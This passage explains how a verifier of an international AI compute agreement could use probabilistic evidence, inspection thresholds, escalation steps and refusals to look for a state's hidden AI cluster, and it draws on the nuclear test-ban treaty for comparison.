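Construction traces can also make operational evidence more convincing. The earlier example assumed that one of the 2,000 buildings definitely hid a cluster. If the verifier thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that a hidden site exists at all, three independent positive tests at one building raise its probability to 26 percent, not 77. Suppose a chip registry then shows that 100,000 accelerators have disappeared, with no information about where they went, and the verifier raises the initial estimate from 10 percent to 50. The same three tests now give 63 percent.

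### From a weak trace to an inspection

A verifier does not need proof of a violation to justify looking more closely. In the earlier example, a building flagged by two independent tests has a 15 percent chance of being the hidden site, which is too low to support an accusation. But only about five innocent sites would remain on the list with the hidden one, and inspecting all six would be a modest job.

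Whether to inspect depends on the drawbacks of an inspection as well as the probability of finding a hidden site. If the benefit of finding one is 50 times the harm and expense of an inspection, inspecting is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 2 percent. One positive test gives a probability of only 0.9 percent, and two with shared errors give 1.8 percent, but two independent positive tests give a probability well above the threshold. An inspection might also expose secrets and cause resentment, and this harm raises the threshold, so it would be higher for a military base than for a warehouse.

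Baker and colleagues describe several steps that a verifier could take when the evidence is ambiguous:

1. Ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. Arms control agreements have used such bodies to settle misunderstandings.
2. Investigate the particular site, organization or employees more intensively, for example with more satellite images, analysts or interviews.
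3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, with the other side's cooperation.
4. In extreme cases, demand that the owner switch off some or all of its declared AI clusters during the investigation.

They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, to discourage a state from committing many small violations that each fall short of proof. Switching off declared clusters would pressure the government to resolve the case, though it would not stop a hidden cluster.

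Suppose electricity records show an unexplained demand of 150 megawatts, and the government says the building is an aluminum smelter. The verifier can check for the 34 truckloads of raw materials a day that a smelter of that size would need. If a week of images shows almost no freight, the government's explanation has failed. But the building could still be an undeclared cryptocurrency mine, which would not violate the agreement. Inspectors could distinguish a mine from an AI facility in an afternoon by looking at the chips.

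Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not yet entered into force, a member could likewise request an inspection based on a suspicious seismic signal, without first proving that anyone had tested a weapon. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve. The inspection area could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, so the evidence would need to identify only an area, not an exact address. A similar rule for AI could let a verifier act on a builder's vague account of a site near a particular town.

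A refusal to allow an inspection would also be informative. Suppose 80 percent of governments hiding a cluster would refuse, compared with 10 percent of innocent ones with other secrets to protect. A refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise the probability of a hidden cluster from 15 percent to 59 percent. That is still far from proof that the building contains accelerators. But if the agreement required governments to admit inspectors, the refusal would itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat such a lack of cooperation as a sign of a more serious violation.
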